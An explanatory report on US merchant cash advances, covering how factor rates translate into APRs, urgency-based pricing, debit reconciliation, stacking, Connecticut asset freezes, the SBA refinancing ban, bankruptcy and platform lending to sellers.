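Owners or their brokers can alter a bank statement before uploading it. The Malaysian system checks for mismatched fonts, shifted layouts, odd pixel patterns and inconsistencies in the file's hidden data, and sends suspicious statements to a person. It also maps transfers between accounts to find money moving in circles, which can inflate a firm's apparent sales. The software can also cause problems by misreading honest statements. Ng and colleagues report about 98% accuracy in copying transaction tables from six Malaysian banks, the best result among the methods they tried.

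A live connection to the bank account makes forgery much harder, which is one of DecisionLogic's selling points. An owner can still connect only the healthiest of several accounts. The connection also depends on the bank giving the data company access, which no federal data-sharing rule requires for business accounts.

The CFPB issued a rule in October 2024 under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. It would make banks share a customer's account data, generally free of charge, with companies the customer has authorized. But the CFPB's *§ 1033.111 Coverage of data providers* limits this duty to consumer products, mainly credit cards and accounts that fall under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments. Regulation E (CFPB, 2016) covers accounts that people open mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover the restaurant's business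 account, though it may cover a personal checking account that an owner uses to run a tiny firm.

Even the consumer open banking rule is on hold. Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* reports that on October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes rewriting it, halting deadlines that would have begun on June 30, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Its contents were not yet public. The most contested question was whether banks may charge for data access.

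Business lenders have managed without a rule, since they mostly use the same intermediaries as consumer lenders, as Howell and colleagues note. Their access depends on agreements between banks and data companies. A bank could raise its fees or cut off access, and a small firm would have no federal right under the 2024 rule to have its records sent to a cheaper lender. The rule would also require companies that receive consumer data to give disclosures and accept limits on how they handle it. A restaurant owner who connects a business account to get a quote would have neither protection under the rule and would have to rely on the terms accepted on the lender's website.

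## How offers are priced and presented

The restaurant is offered $50,000 now in exchange for $65,000 of its future sales, a factor rate of 1.30. The offer's annual percentage rate (APR) is about 115%. An owner who reads the factor rate as 30% interest may find the offer expensive but not absurd, since some credit cards have APRs of about 30%.

### From a factor rate to an APR

To find the APR, treat the advance as a loan and look for the daily rate *r* at which the 120 debits are worth exactly $50,000 on the day the money arrives:

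50,000 = 541.67 ÷ (1 + *r*) + 541.67 ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + 541.67 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹²⁰

The daily rate, found by trial and error in a spreadsheet, is about 0.455%. The funder can debit the account on about 252 business days a year, so the annual rate is 0.455% × 252, or about 115%.

The annual rate is higher than 30% for two reasons. The restaurant starts repaying almost at once, so on average it has the use of only about $27,500 of the funder's money, and $15,000 is about 55% of that. The 55% also covers only 120 business days, and scaling it up to a year of 252 business days gives 115%.

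Because the factor rate doesn't account for repayment time, the same 1.30 rate can correspond to very different APRs. If the funder collected the $65,000 in 60 debits of $1,083.33, the APR would be about 228%, compared with about 58% for 240 debits of $270.83. Fees can also be easy to miss. If the funder keeps $2,500 of the advance as a fee, the restaurant receives $47,500 but still owes $65,000. The APR rises to about 139%, while the contract can still show a $50,000 advance and a 1.30 factor rate. As Levitin points out, no federal law requires business funders to state the amount net of fees.

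Levitin accepts that nobody pays an APR as such. An owner who needs cash for three weeks to fill a confirmed order may care more about the $15,000 cost than the 115% APR. But the dollar cost can mislead too. At 16% a year, the average in the study by Howell and colleagues, a three-year loan of $50,000 costs about $13,300 in interest. That is nearly as much as the advance costs, but the borrower has three years to repay instead of six months.

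If the debits follow actual sales, nobody knows in advance how long repayment will take, so the APR can only be estimated. Funders say APR is therefore the wrong measure for a purchase of future sales. California requires the estimate anyway, and the advocacy group Small Business Majority supports the requirement. The group's head, John Arensmeyer, told NPR that MCAs cost the equivalent of 94% a year on average, which is close to the restaurant's price.

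### Percentages that are not the price

Levitin describes a $400,000 loan that World Business Lenders made in 2015 to Homes by DeRamo, a family building firm in Florida. The loan summary gave the interest as a dollar total, and its only percentage was a 15% penalty for early repayment. The actual rate appeared in the fine print of the agreement as 0.331515959726% per day. That comes to more than 121% a year, though a hurried reader could take it for 33%. The family alleged that the lender had told them the rate was 15%. The firm defaulted after seven months and sued, and the parties settled privately.

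MCA contracts often contain a "specified percentage", which is the share of sales that the funder collects. The restaurant's would be 10%. This percentage doesn't determine the cost of the advance, since two advances can each take 10% of sales but have factor rates of 1.1 and 1.5. If it is the only percentage in the contract, an owner used to consumer loans could easily mistake it for a low interest rate.

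The layout of MCA contracts can add to the confusion. Federal law requires consumer lenders to disclose the cost of a loan, and many use a model form with four boxes, three for dollar amounts and one for the APR. Levitin reproduces MCA contracts from Rapid Finance and Knight Capital Funding that also have four boxes, three with dollar amounts and one with a percentage. In Rapid Finance's version, "Discount Charge" replaces the consumer form's "Finance Charge", and the percentage is the share of daily sales. Levitin argues that a reasonable owner could mistake it for an APR, but does not test this on owners. BCL, a Baltimore-area lender that refinances such debt, told Maryland legislators that most of the firms it helps did not know their APR.

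### A clam bar's APRs

Randazzo's Clam Bar, a Brooklyn restaurant hurt by the pandemic, took a series of MCAs in 2022. Levitin used court records to calculate the APRs of four of them, which the funders had not disclosed. Levitin multiplies the daily rate by 365, as if the funder debited the account every day of the year. The last column multiplies it by 252 business days instead, as in the running example.

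| Funder | Received | Owed | Factor rate | Expected debits | APR (365 days) | APR (252 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lendini | $73,500 | $108,750 | 1.48 | 180 | 170% | 117% |
| Forever Funding | $58,500 | $97,500 | 1.67 | 50 | 811% | 560% |
| Seamless Capital | $50,000 | $78,950 | 1.58 | 44 | 854% | 590% |
| Novac Equities | $72,000 | $127,920 | 1.78 | 20 | 2,275% | 1,570% |

Lendini's factor rate was much higher than 1.30, but its APR was almost the same as the example restaurant's because Lendini spread repayment over 180 debits. The Forever Funding and Novac contracts both specified 18% of sales, but one APR was nearly three times the other. An owner comparing factor rates or specified percentages would have missed most of the difference.

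The 2,275% APR may be too high because Levitin assumes that Novac's $6,396 payment was daily. If that payment was 18% of sales, Randazzo's was selling about $35,500 of food and drink a day, but the Forever Funding contract, signed about two weeks earlier, implies daily sales of about $10,800. Either Novac greatly overestimated sales, or it meant to collect less often than daily. With weekly payments, the APR would be about 324%, which is still ruinous. Randazzo's had defaulted on all its advances by August 2022.

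### Many lenders and one offer

In most markets, a seller charging such prices would lose its customers to a cheaper rival. Levitin uses the Diamond paradox, a result about search costs, to explain why this may not happen in small-business lending.

Suppose every funder would advance the restaurant $50,000 in return for $60,000. Getting a second offer would cost the owner about $1,500, counting lost time and the risk that the first offer expires. If one funder asks for $61,000, the owner signs, because a second offer would save only $1,000. The other funders can do the same, and once $61,000 is the going price, a funder can ask for $62,000 for the same reason. The price climbs until the owner would rather go without the money. A funder gains nothing by cutting its price, because owners learn the price only after applying, so a lower one doesn't attract them.

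In Levitin's view, a firm that several lenders have refused has little choice of offers. If the owner does get a second offer, confusing price displays may make it hard to tell which is cheaper. Lenders therefore compete to reach the owner first rather than to offer the best terms.

The paradox depends on owners seeing one offer at a time and on all of them finding it a burden to search further. A broker who sends an application to five funders and shows the owner every reply would weaken it. So would requiring funders to quote a standard price before an owner applies. More lenders or better lending software do not by themselves change the result. Vives and Ye (2024) model lenders at different distances from the firms they lend to. In their model, technology makes lenders compete harder only if it reduces the disadvantage of being far from a borrower. Otherwise competition stays the same,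 although investment and lenders' profits rise.

### Risk, speed and the cost of selling

Funders reply that their prices reflect the cost of lending quickly to risky firms. The study by Howell and colleagues found a default rate of 17%. If that share of such restaurants failed halfway through repayment, the losses would use up about $5,500 of the $15,000 markup. A 10% broker's commission would take another $5,000, leaving about $4,500 for other costs and profit.

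Small, short advances also have high APRs because checking an application costs about the same whether the firm borrows for six months or three years. On the restaurant's advance, each $1,000 of cost that the funder passes on adds seven or eight points of APR. An APR of 115% therefore does not prove that the funder makes a large profit, and the same funder could lose money at 60%.

Some evidence shows that online lenders' prices follow risk. VoxChina's *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* summarizes research on an Indian online lender. Small firms that relied more on digital payments paid lower interest rates and defaulted less, even after the researchers controlled for ordinary credit scores. In American consumer lending, Di Maggio and Yao found that online lenders' customers were significantly more likely to default than neighbors with the same characteristics who borrowed from traditional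 lenders. Online lenders' prices probably reflect this higher risk.

Risk explains only part of the price. The broker's $5,000 pays for finding the customer. If funders can't win owners by charging less, they will spend money to reach them first and pass that expense on to them. A funder could therefore earn an ordinary profit while its customers pay far more than they would if it competed on price. Some of the high costs in its accounts would exist only because owners don't compare prices.

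By contrast, Codat, which sells financial data to lenders, says in *The banking infrastructure that lets you serve every account* that many lenders compete on price for small firms, and that an uncompetitive rate is a leading reason for rejecting an offer. But Codat is addressing payment companies, whose merchants may have better choices than a firm that two banks have just refused. Few online applicants in the Reserve Banks' survey chose their lender on cost.

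### Pricing by urgency

Funders know that many applicants are too desperate to shop around, and software could also estimate how desperate each applicant is. Gillis (2025), in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination*, separates two ways of personalizing the price of credit. Risk-based pricing charges a borrower more because the loan is more likely to go bad, while demand-based pricing charges more because the lender expects that borrower to accept a higher price. Under demand-based pricing, two firms with identical risk can get different offers.

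A lender that sets prices by what each applicant will accept needs a second model alongside the one that predicts default. This model estimates the chance that an applicant will accept at each price. The lender multiplies that chance by its profit at that price and offers the price with the highest result. In the invented example below, two restaurants each want $50,000 and are equally likely to fail. Allowing for defaults, the funder breaks even on either at $57,500. One owner is patient, and the other has to pay staff on Friday.

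| Amount owed | Profit if the owner signs | Patient owner signs | Expected profit | Urgent owner signs | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $2,500 | 60% | $1,500 | 90% | $2,250 |
| $65,000 | $7,500 | 15% | $1,125 | 80% | $6,000 |
| $70,000 | $12,500 | 2% | $250 | 60% | $7,500 |

The funder offers the patient owner $60,000 and the urgent one $70,000, and the $10,000 difference has nothing to do with risk.

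Whether personalized pricing makes the urgent owner worse off depends on what the funder would charge if it had to offer everyone the same price. With twenty patient applicants for each urgent one, its best single price would be $60,000, because a higher price would lose the patient owners. If half the applicants were urgent, its best single price would be $70,000. Personalized prices would then leave the urgent owner no worse off and bring in patient owners who would otherwise decline. Economists who defend price discrimination have this second case in mind. Many MCA applicants are probably urgent, so uniform prices may already be high, and a pricing model would have less room to raise them.

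Gillis argues that borrowers accept higher prices when they are short of cash, know less about loans or expect a refusal, and that lenders can identify these borrowers. In many other markets, the rich are willing to pay the most. Higher prices can also cause the defaults they appear to reflect. The urgent owner pays $583 a day over 120 debits and the patient owner pays $500, so the urgent owner's restaurant is more likely to fail. A default model trained on the results could then rate urgent owners as riskier, which would make the higher price look justified.

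The bank records that funders already collect could supply the data for such a system. They show low balances, failed payments and the date of the next payroll, all of which may indicate urgency as well as risk. In *Pricing Optimization*, a sales page, the credit bureau Experian advises lenders to study how customers respond to price, so that they can offer each customer the price that maximizes profit. The factors it lists include how urgent the decision is and whether other lenders are available. The page describes lending in general and does not show that any MCA funder prices this way.

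Estimating how customers respond to prices is difficult because past prices were not random. If a lender gave its best rates to customers who threatened to leave, its records will mix the effect of the rate with the effect of the kind of customer who got it. *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) tests machine-learning methods meant to correct for this problem. A lender can also vary its prices at random and watch who accepts. A large online consumer lender did so, and DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021) used the results to estimate borrowers' demand and the lender's costs. Older, ordinary data can be enough. *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (2023) tests its pricing method on an American car lender's online applications from 2002 to 2004, which record the rate each approved applicant was offered and whether the applicant took the loan.

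### Evidence from other credit markets

The best evidence that lenders charge for more than risk comes from American mortgages. Government-backed companies buy many of these loans at set prices, which frees the original lender from the risk of default, so any interest above the set price must pay for something else. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this to compare borrowers of equivalent risk. Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing, or $765 million a year in total. The researchers suggest that algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or may identify borrowers who shop around less.

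The same research also gives some support to algorithms. The racial gap in pricing was about 40% smaller at online lenders, according to *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2020), perhaps because no loan officer judged the customer in person. Another study, described by Gillis, compared similar borrowers with similar mortgages and found that the rate at the 90th percentile was 0.54 points above the rate at the 10th, a difference worth about $6,500 on a $250,000 loan. These gaps are tiny next to the APRs on MCAs, but regulation leaves mortgage lenders little room to charge what a customer will bear, far less than MCA funders have.

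On its results call for the second quarter of 2026, Upstart (2026), an AI lending company, said that it "began optimizing our take rates" on loans made through car dealers. The take rate is the share of each loan that Upstart earns in fees. According to a Chinese-language summary published with the transcript, Upstart adjusts the rate on car purchases based on how competitive the deal is. It is unclear from the call how much of the change reaches the borrower.

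Evidence from small-business credit is much thinner. A 2003 study that Gillis cites found that Black-owned firms paid a percentage point more than equally creditworthy white-owned firms, but it predates these tools and does not show why. In *The Secret to Reviving Your Alternative Lending Business*, Dickerson (2017), a former chief data scientist at an MCA funder, told funders that machine learning could help them double their "win-rate" without looking at more applications. That suggests predicting which owners will sign, which is half of demand-based pricing, but Dickerson worked for a company selling the software. Unit, which supplies financial software to other companies, says in its *Merchant Cash Advance Guide* that a machine-learning model assesses the merchant, who then sees several final offers to choose from. A patent application, *Constrained Offer Generation*, describes automated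 analysis that influences which businesses get loan offers, how large the loans are and what they cost. None of these sources shows a funder charging a firm more because it is desperate, and no known study measures this in small-business credit.

Researchers could use a funder's records to measure whether it charges more for urgency. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) demonstrates a method on an online personal-loan platform that gave its researchers every variable in its underwriting model. They tested whether loans to one group earned more than loans to another, because unusually profitable loans suggest prices above the group's true risk. They found that the platform's algorithm favored Black borrowers and men. The same test on MCAs would compare firms with equal predicted risk, some with payroll due within days and some with cash to spare. If the urgent firms' advances earned more after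 defaults and costs, the funder would be charging for urgency. Researchers would also need the pricing code to find out whether a model had learned to target urgency or had only copied the habits of the salespeople who set earlier prices.

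## How repayment is taken, and how debts multiply

On the business day after the $50,000 arrives, the funder takes its first $541.67 from the restaurant's bank account through the ACH network, the electronic system that also carries payroll deposits. The owner authorizes all 120 debits when signing the contract, and software submits them on schedule. This step is almost fully automatic and needs no AI. Texas now allows these automatic debits only when the funder's claim on the firm's receivables ranks first, according to the International Factoring Association's *AFA State Legislative/Regulatory Update*.

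Funders who take a true percentage of each day's sales can have the card processor split the card receipts. Husch Blackwell says about 70% of advances are repaid this way, but the figure comes from an industry statistics website. *Revenue-Based Finance in Bankruptcy and Beyond* (Bruce, 2025) describes daily or weekly bank debits as the usual method. Bruce, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, works mainly from court cases, and firms whose payments fall automatically with sales probably end up in court less often.

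### Setting the debit, and resetting it

A funder can set the debit by multiplying the business's average monthly sales by the percentage it is buying, then dividing by the number of business days in a month. For the restaurant, that is 10% of $113,400, divided by 21, or $540. If the sales estimate is wrong, the debit will take a larger or smaller share of sales than agreed. The law firm Shipman & Goodwin's *Merchant Cash Advance Litigation in Connecticut* warns that debits can take well over half of a business's past average daily income.

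Bruce also reports allegations, from New York's 2024 suit against the funder Yellowstone Capital, that some funders choose the contract percentage to block later reductions in the debit. If the restaurant's contract set the percentage at 25% and the daily debit were still $541.67, the owner could not ask for a reduction until sales had fallen by 60%, to below $2,167 a day, because only then would the debit exceed the funder's share.

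If the contract states the true percentage, 10%, the owner can ask for reconciliation much sooner. If sales fall 40% after the 40th debit, to $3,240 a day, the fixed $540 debit rises from 10% to 16.7% of sales. Reconciliation would reset it to $324, and the restaurant would have 134 more business days, instead of 80, to pay the remaining $43,333. Bruce adapts a funder's advertisement in which a coffee shop in a ski town pays 10% of its daily revenue, so its payments are larger in winter and smaller in summer, and it repays its advance in six months.

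Many contracts offer much less. Under one clause that Bruce quotes, the owner may ask for a change once a month, the funder "may" make it, and any change applies only to future debits. Another funder accepted requests on five days a month and could demand documents first, which a federal judge thought could be a pretext for refusing. *Merchant Cash Advance Claims in Bankruptcy*, by Coates and Markham, discusses a contract that left any adjustment to the funder's sole discretion. Courts look at such terms when deciding whether an advance is really a loan.

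Delay alone can hurt the restaurant. If its sales drop just after the monthly window closes, it pays about $218 a day more than the agreed share for about 21 business days, or almost $4,600 in total. The extra payments reduce the balance, but they take cash from the restaurant while its sales are down.

The trade site Funder Intel says in *Two Senators Say the SBA Is Trapping Small Businesses in MCA Debt* that funders who take fixed debits must still adjust them to match actual sales when customers ask. Bruce finds that for many firms that asked, the contract barred an adjustment or the funder simply refused. Court cases overstate how often requests fail, since an owner who gets a lower debit has no reason to sue, and nobody seems to have counted the requests that funders grant.

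Software could remove most of this difficulty. A funder with a live connection to the restaurant's bank account can already see that sales have fallen, and could lower the debit the same week. It is a contractual choice, rather than a technical limit, that the owner must know about the right to a lower payment, request it within the allowed period and send in bank statements.

Even prompt reconciliation might not save the restaurant. If costs take 92% of sales, as assumed earlier, it has $259 a day left at the lower sales level. The real amount would be lower because rent doesn't fall with sales. The reset debit of $324 would leave it $65 short each day, compared with $282 under the fixed debit.

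### How one advance becomes several

The restaurant is short $282 a day, so it needs about $22,600 to get through the 80 remaining debits. A broker offers $25,000, which would cover that shortfall but not the new repayments. The owner would repay $35,000 in 80 debits of $437.50, a factor rate of 1.40 and an APR of about 223%.

The two debits together come to $979 a day, or 30% of sales. The $25,000 in new cash would cover them for about 25 business days, or 34 if the owner also put in the $259 a day left after costs. The restaurant would then have 46 debits left on each advance and only $259 a day to pay them with. Over the full 80 days, the gap grows from $22,600 to $32,600, even after counting the $25,000, because the new advance costs $10,000 and has to be repaid over the same 80 days. Even if sales fully recovered the day after signing, the restaurant would keep $432 a day and owe $979.

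The original funder gains from this because, as Bruce points out, its debits take whatever money is in the account, including cash from other funders. The second funder's $25,000 keeps payments to the first funder on time for seven weeks.

The cost of a new advance can also be harder to see when it replaces old debts. In a Minnesota case that Bruce describes, a deeply insolvent company used much of a new advance to pay off earlier funders. Its daily payments fell for a while, mainly because the new debt ran longer. The court treated the deal as an extension of the old debts, at a cost of another $700 a day, and found that the company had not received reasonable value in exchange. Other courts have been reluctant to rule this way, because cash that no one else will provide has some value to a failing firm.

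The same funder may offer a renewal, a new advance that first pays off the old one. Suppose the restaurant is doing well and has made 60 debits, so it owes $32,500. The funder offers another $50,000 for $65,000, keeps $32,500 to clear the old balance, and pays out $17,500. The daily debit stays at $541.67, which makes the offer look painless. But the owner is paying a markup on the old balance, which already included one. The restaurant's debt rises by $32,500 in return for $17,500, so the real factor rate on the new money is 1.86 and the APR is about 175%.

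Timing a renewal offer takes very little technology. The funder's software tracks the balance after every debit, and a simple rule could send the offer once the customer has repaid half. It is unclear how many funders do this.

Husch Blackwell repeats an industry estimate that about a quarter of businesses using merchant cash advances owe on two or more at once, a practice known as stacking. In its suit against Yellowstone, New York described businesses that had promised more than 100% of their receivables to Yellowstone and its affiliates alone, so stacking is not always hidden from the funder. Funder Intel, which defends merchant cash advances, concedes that stacking is a real problem.

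### What happens after a missed debit

MCA contracts usually contain default triggers besides a missed payment, such as closing the business, changing bank accounts or admitting in writing that the firm can't pay its debts. In a Georgia case cited by Coates and Markham, the firm became fully liable if its account held less than twice the daily payment. If both funders used such a term, the restaurant would need a cushion of nearly $2,000, which a slow weekend could use up.

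Default also ends the firm's right to the lower debits that might have prevented it. The reconciliation clause that Bruce quotes applies only until the firm defaults, so an owner who misses a debit before asking for a lower one has no right to the reduction.

The funder can then accelerate the debt, which means demanding the whole balance at once. With two advances, the restaurant runs out of cash after 34 business days. By then it has received $75,000 and repaid $54,958, and the remaining $45,042 falls due immediately. Although the contract says the funder bought a share of future sales and must wait for them, acceleration lets it demand payment without waiting.

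The funder can usually collect through a lien, a legal claim on property that secures a debt. Bruce notes that MCA liens typically cover a large pool of the firm's assets, well beyond the sales the funder bought. The lien on the restaurant could reach its ovens and furniture. The personal guarantee extends the claim to the owner's savings and other property.

A confession of judgment speeds up collection further. The funder files the signed document with an affidavit, and the court can enter a judgment without notifying the owner. New York still permits them, but since 2019 funders have been unable to file them there against people living in other states. Vermont will ban them in merchant cash advances from July 2027, according to the International Factoring Association.

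### Jane and the Connecticut freeze

After New York tightened its law, many funders turned to Connecticut, where they could freeze a borrower's money before winning a case. NPR's *They gave her business a lifeline, then froze all her money* follows Jane, the Indiana owner who agreed to daily debits of $558, through this process. Banks had turned her away because her company was too new. Within weeks of taking the advance in October, she was losing sleep. She eventually took four advances, each new one meant to ease the burden of the last.

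In December a company texted Jane to offer help renegotiating the debts. It told her to stop talking to her funders and block their debits, then collected its fee and disappeared. Her contract defined default as two or more missed payments, so the blocked debits put her in default. The funder froze every account she had, including one she shared with her daughter, and Jane found out when her daughter's debit card stopped working at college. She calculated that the business could last no more than ten days.

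Neither Jane nor her New York funder was in Connecticut, but page 9 of the 21-page contract specified Connecticut law, and her bank had a branch in the state. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Prejudgment Remedies* (2026), a business can waive its right to notice and a hearing before a creditor freezes its assets. The creditor's lawyer can then issue the writ for the freeze without a court order. The creditor must attach a copy of the waiver and swear to facts showing that it will probably win, taking known defenses into account, but no judge reviews the affidavit before the freeze. In Jane's case, a state marshal took the papers to the bank.

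Jane could have challenged the freeze, but that meant hiring a Connecticut lawyer and waiting a week or more without access to her money. Notice of that right was supposed to come by mail, and she doesn't recall seeing it. She borrowed from friends, hired a lawyer and settled within days for a large payment. The freeze pressured her to settle whether or not the funder would have won at trial. One New York funder said in a 2022 deposition that the procedure was probably the best way to get a defaulted merchant "to speak to you again".

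Cash-advance companies made 32 filings under this procedure in 2020 and 188 in 2021, 112 of them by companies connected to one man, according to The Daily Upside's *Predatory Lenders Are Using an Obscure Connecticut Law to Freeze Clients Money*. One pharmacy near Houston had $14,600 frozen, and its owner agreed to add $10,000 to a loan at 700% annual interest to get the money released.

Before Jane signed, Connecticut had passed a law making these waivers unenforceable in contracts signed from July 1, 2024. The 2023 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Waiver provisions re provider obtaining prejudgment remedy* (2026), covers sales-based financing of up to $250,000, so it should have covered Jane's. NPR reports that some funders' lawyers interpreted the law their own way and carried on. A borrower could dispute that interpretation in court only after the freeze had begun.

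As the House passed it, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Commercial Financing* (2026) would have voided the waivers in new contracts from October 2026 and would later have removed the $250,000 ceiling. Jared Alfin, a lawyer whose firm has pursued hundreds of similar cases, told legislators that funders would lose their security against merchants who take the money and never repay it. An owner who gets advance notice could indeed empty the account, but under the bill a funder could still have asked a judge to freeze it.

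Even a trade group for funders, the Revenue Based Finance Coalition, supported banning the waivers, but it opposed the bill because it also required funders to disclose an estimated APR. Most of the industry objections in the Connecticut General Assembly Banking Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) also concern APR. According to the bill's fiscal note, Connecticut's banking department had received only ten complaints about sales-based financing in the previous year. That number probably understates the harm, because borrowers like Jane live outside Connecticut.

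The bill appears to have died in the Senate. Bill Sponsor's *Connecticut House Bill 5211* (2026) shows that the House passed it on April 27 and it reached the Senate's calendar the next day. LegiPlex's *Connecticut 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026), which includes enactments from late May, lists no later action on it. Pinho's *2026 Acts Affecting Banks* (2026), the legislative research office's June summary of the session's significant banking laws, lists no such change either. The legislature amended the freezing procedure in 2025, but only to set a deadline for returning the papers to court. Connecticut's protection is therefore still the 2023 law, with its ceiling and disputed meaning.

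Jane's funder used scheduled debits, a standard contract, a sworn statement and a marshal, none of which required AI. It is not publicly known whether MCA funders use AI to decide whom to pursue or to contact owners who have fallen behind. A funder with live account access could use software to detect a falling balance or a rival's debit and prepare default papers within hours. It could also use the same information to offer a lower payment.

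### Refinancing, and the SBA's closed door

The simplest way out of the advances is to pay them off with a cheaper, longer loan. If the restaurant could borrow the $45,042 it owes for five years at 13%, it would pay about $1,025 a month, close to what the two funders take in a single day.

Some firms used SBA-guaranteed loans to refinance such debts until June 1, 2025, when new procedures made merchant cash advances and factoring agreements ineligible. The ban covers the agency's standard 7(a) loans and several related programs, according to deBanked's *SBA Places Restrictions on Use of Proceeds to Refinance Merchant Cash Advances* (2025).

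One reason for the ban is that a refinancing loan pays the funder in full, including its markup, while taxpayers take on most of the risk that the firm will still fail. The International Factoring Association's *SBA Refinancing Rules Have Changed* lists the use of public guarantees to pay off private high-cost debt among the concerns that had grown as MCA volumes rose. Easy refinancing could also encourage funders to advance more to weak firms, knowing that a refinancing loan might repay them.

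Senators Ed Markey and Ron Wyden disagreed in a letter made public in May 2026. According to American Banker's *Dems say SBA left businesses vulnerable to 'predatory' financing*, they said the change closed "an essential escape route" for firms trapped in MCA debt, many of them hit by tariffs. They asked the SBA to explain its reasons and say whether it would allow refinancing again. The agency did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Eda Henries, who advises small businesses, described one client who was considering both business and personal bankruptcy because SBA refinancing was no longer available.

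In the industry's reply, Funder Intel objected to calling all such financing predatory, but agreed that the ban "just removes the exit ramp" for firms already in debt. Funders have an interest in a program that repays them. Still, the ban doesn't stop a restaurant from taking an advance, and it burdens owners who already have one. The SBA could have limited the cost to taxpayers by refinancing only what a firm had received and not yet repaid, so that the funder would forgo its markup. For the restaurant, that would be about $20,000 instead of $45,042. It is unclear how many firms had refinanced advances through the SBA before the ban.

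Owners who have no nonprofit lender, bank or relative to turn to may try debt-settlement companies. Some of these companies may negotiate real reductions, but Jane's experience shows the danger of missing payments on their advice.

### Bankruptcy and its debt limit

Bankruptcy stops most collection against a firm while a court sorts out its debts. Small firms usually want Subchapter V, a faster and cheaper version of Chapter 11, which lets a US business keep operating while it reorganizes. Coates and Markham write that most small firms in Subchapter V now seem to have at least one merchant cash advance (MCA) funder among their creditors.

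A restaurant may do better in bankruptcy than its contracts suggest. A secured creditor's priority extends only to the value of its collateral when the firm files, and a restaurant has almost no unpaid invoices for a funder to claim. The funder may also claim sales made after the filing, but Coates and Markham argue that this claim should fail whether the advance was a loan or a sale. If it was a loan, bankruptcy law generally stops an old lien from attaching to new income. If it was a sale, the restaurant could not have transferred income from sales it had not yet made. An Indiana bankruptcy court reached a similar result in 2024. A lien on the restaurant's equipment could still have value, unless a bank or the tax authorities have priority.

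The firm may also recover some of the debits taken shortly before it filed for bankruptcy, if they gave the funder more than its fair share compared with other creditors. Bruce reports that several courts have allowed this even where the advance might be a true sale. Coates and Markham say that many funders file no claim in these cases, to avoid the bankruptcy court's authority.

Subchapter V is open only to firms whose debts are within a limit, which was $7.5 million until June 2024 and is now $3,424,000, according to the law firm Fredrikson's *Fast Cash, Slow Relief*. The restaurant is under the limit, but several stacked advances on top of a bank loan, taxes and rent could push a larger firm over it. That firm would be left with ordinary Chapter 11, which costs more and gives creditors more control. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2026 would restore the $7.5 million limit, but Fredrikson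 still described them as pending after June.

How merchant cash advances (MCAs) count toward the debt limit is disputed. One court excluded several MCAs because the funders had claimed they were sales. Excluding them would help a firm qualify. Bruce doubts the court's reasoning because bankruptcy law defines debt broadly and MCA contracts leave firms owing a lot after a default. Lawyers can't yet rely on the exclusion.

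The restaurant's bankruptcy would not release its owner from the personal guarantee, so the owner might have to file as well. Bankruptcy courts can refuse relief to people who have acted dishonestly, and desperate measures can look dishonest afterward. Bruce cites a California owner who lost the right to have debts wiped out after, among other things, opening a new account to escape the daily debits. Funders have also asked courts to rule that a debt survives bankruptcy because the borrower hid earlier advances when applying. An owner who conceals the first advance to get the second may still owe the second after bankruptcy.

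## Platforms that lend to their own sellers

A funder that collects from a bank account can lose track of the money when the owner opens another account. A marketplace or payment company that lends to its sellers faces less of this risk because it receives customers' money first, keeps its share and passes on the rest. It also already holds the sales records that other lenders have to ask for.

### From sales record to deduction

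Square, which processes card payments for shops and restaurants, reviews its American sellers' accounts every day. When a seller qualifies, a loan offer appears in their online dashboard without their requesting it. The owner chooses an amount with a slider, which also changes the fee and the share of each day's card sales that Square will deduct until the owner has repaid the loan. In 2024 the company told British sellers, in *The next move is yours with a small business loan*, that "our algorithm may create loan offers" based on their sales, payment frequency and mix of new and regular customers.

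Lenders can also use a model to help decide how quickly a loan should be repaid. Square Capital (2019) told California's financial regulator that its risk model gave each loan a target payback period at the offer stage. For the same fee, a shorter target means a higher APR.

PayPal and Shopify work in much the same way. According to PayPal's *Working capital*, a business account needs 90 days of history and $15,000 of PayPal sales in a year, and PayPal does not check the owner's personal credit. Shopify offers both loans and merchant cash advances, and prices the advances by factor rate.

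Other platforms bring in outside funders. Amazon lent to its own sellers from 2011, but Fortune (2024) reported that it was ending those loans. Sellers can now take an advance from Parafin. Amazon says the advance has a fixed fee and is repaid from a portion of future sales. In December 2025 Slope, the lender whose payment forecasts Wu and Huang described, began offering credit lines inside Amazon seller accounts. Slope (2025) promised AI underwriting, approvals in minutes and credit limits that can rise automatically with cash flow. Walmart, by contrast, became a direct MCA funder in 2024, though it also works with outside funders, according to deBanked (2026). Intuit, which sells the QuickBooks accounting software, made $3.5 billion of term loans to small firms in its 2025 fiscal year, up from $1.8 billion the year before.

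### What the published fees come to

Sellers usually learn the price only when they get an offer. PayPal advertises a "competitively priced fixed fee" without a figure, and the comparison site LendingTree lists PayPal's APR as "Not disclosed". Shopify publishes no range either, but Finder found an example on Shopify's site of a $650 fee on $5,000. The table compares the available examples with the restaurant's advance, using the same APR method as before.

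| Offer | Received | Owed | Factor rate | APR, repaid in 120 business days | APR, repaid in 252 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, US example | $16,200 | $18,000 | 1.11 | 45% | 21% |
| Square, UK typical offer (2024) | £10,000 | £11,325 | 1.13 | 53% | 25% |
| Shopify example | $5,000 | $5,650 | 1.13 | 52% | 25% |
| The restaurant's MCA | $50,000 | $65,000 | 1.30 | 115% | 55% |

The companies chose these examples, and a weak seller may be offered worse terms. Still, at Square's American price the restaurant would owe about $55,600, some $9,400 less than it owes its funder. If Square took 10% of its sales and all its customers paid by card, the restaurant would finish repaying in about 103 business days at an APR of 52%, which is cheap only compared with an MCA.

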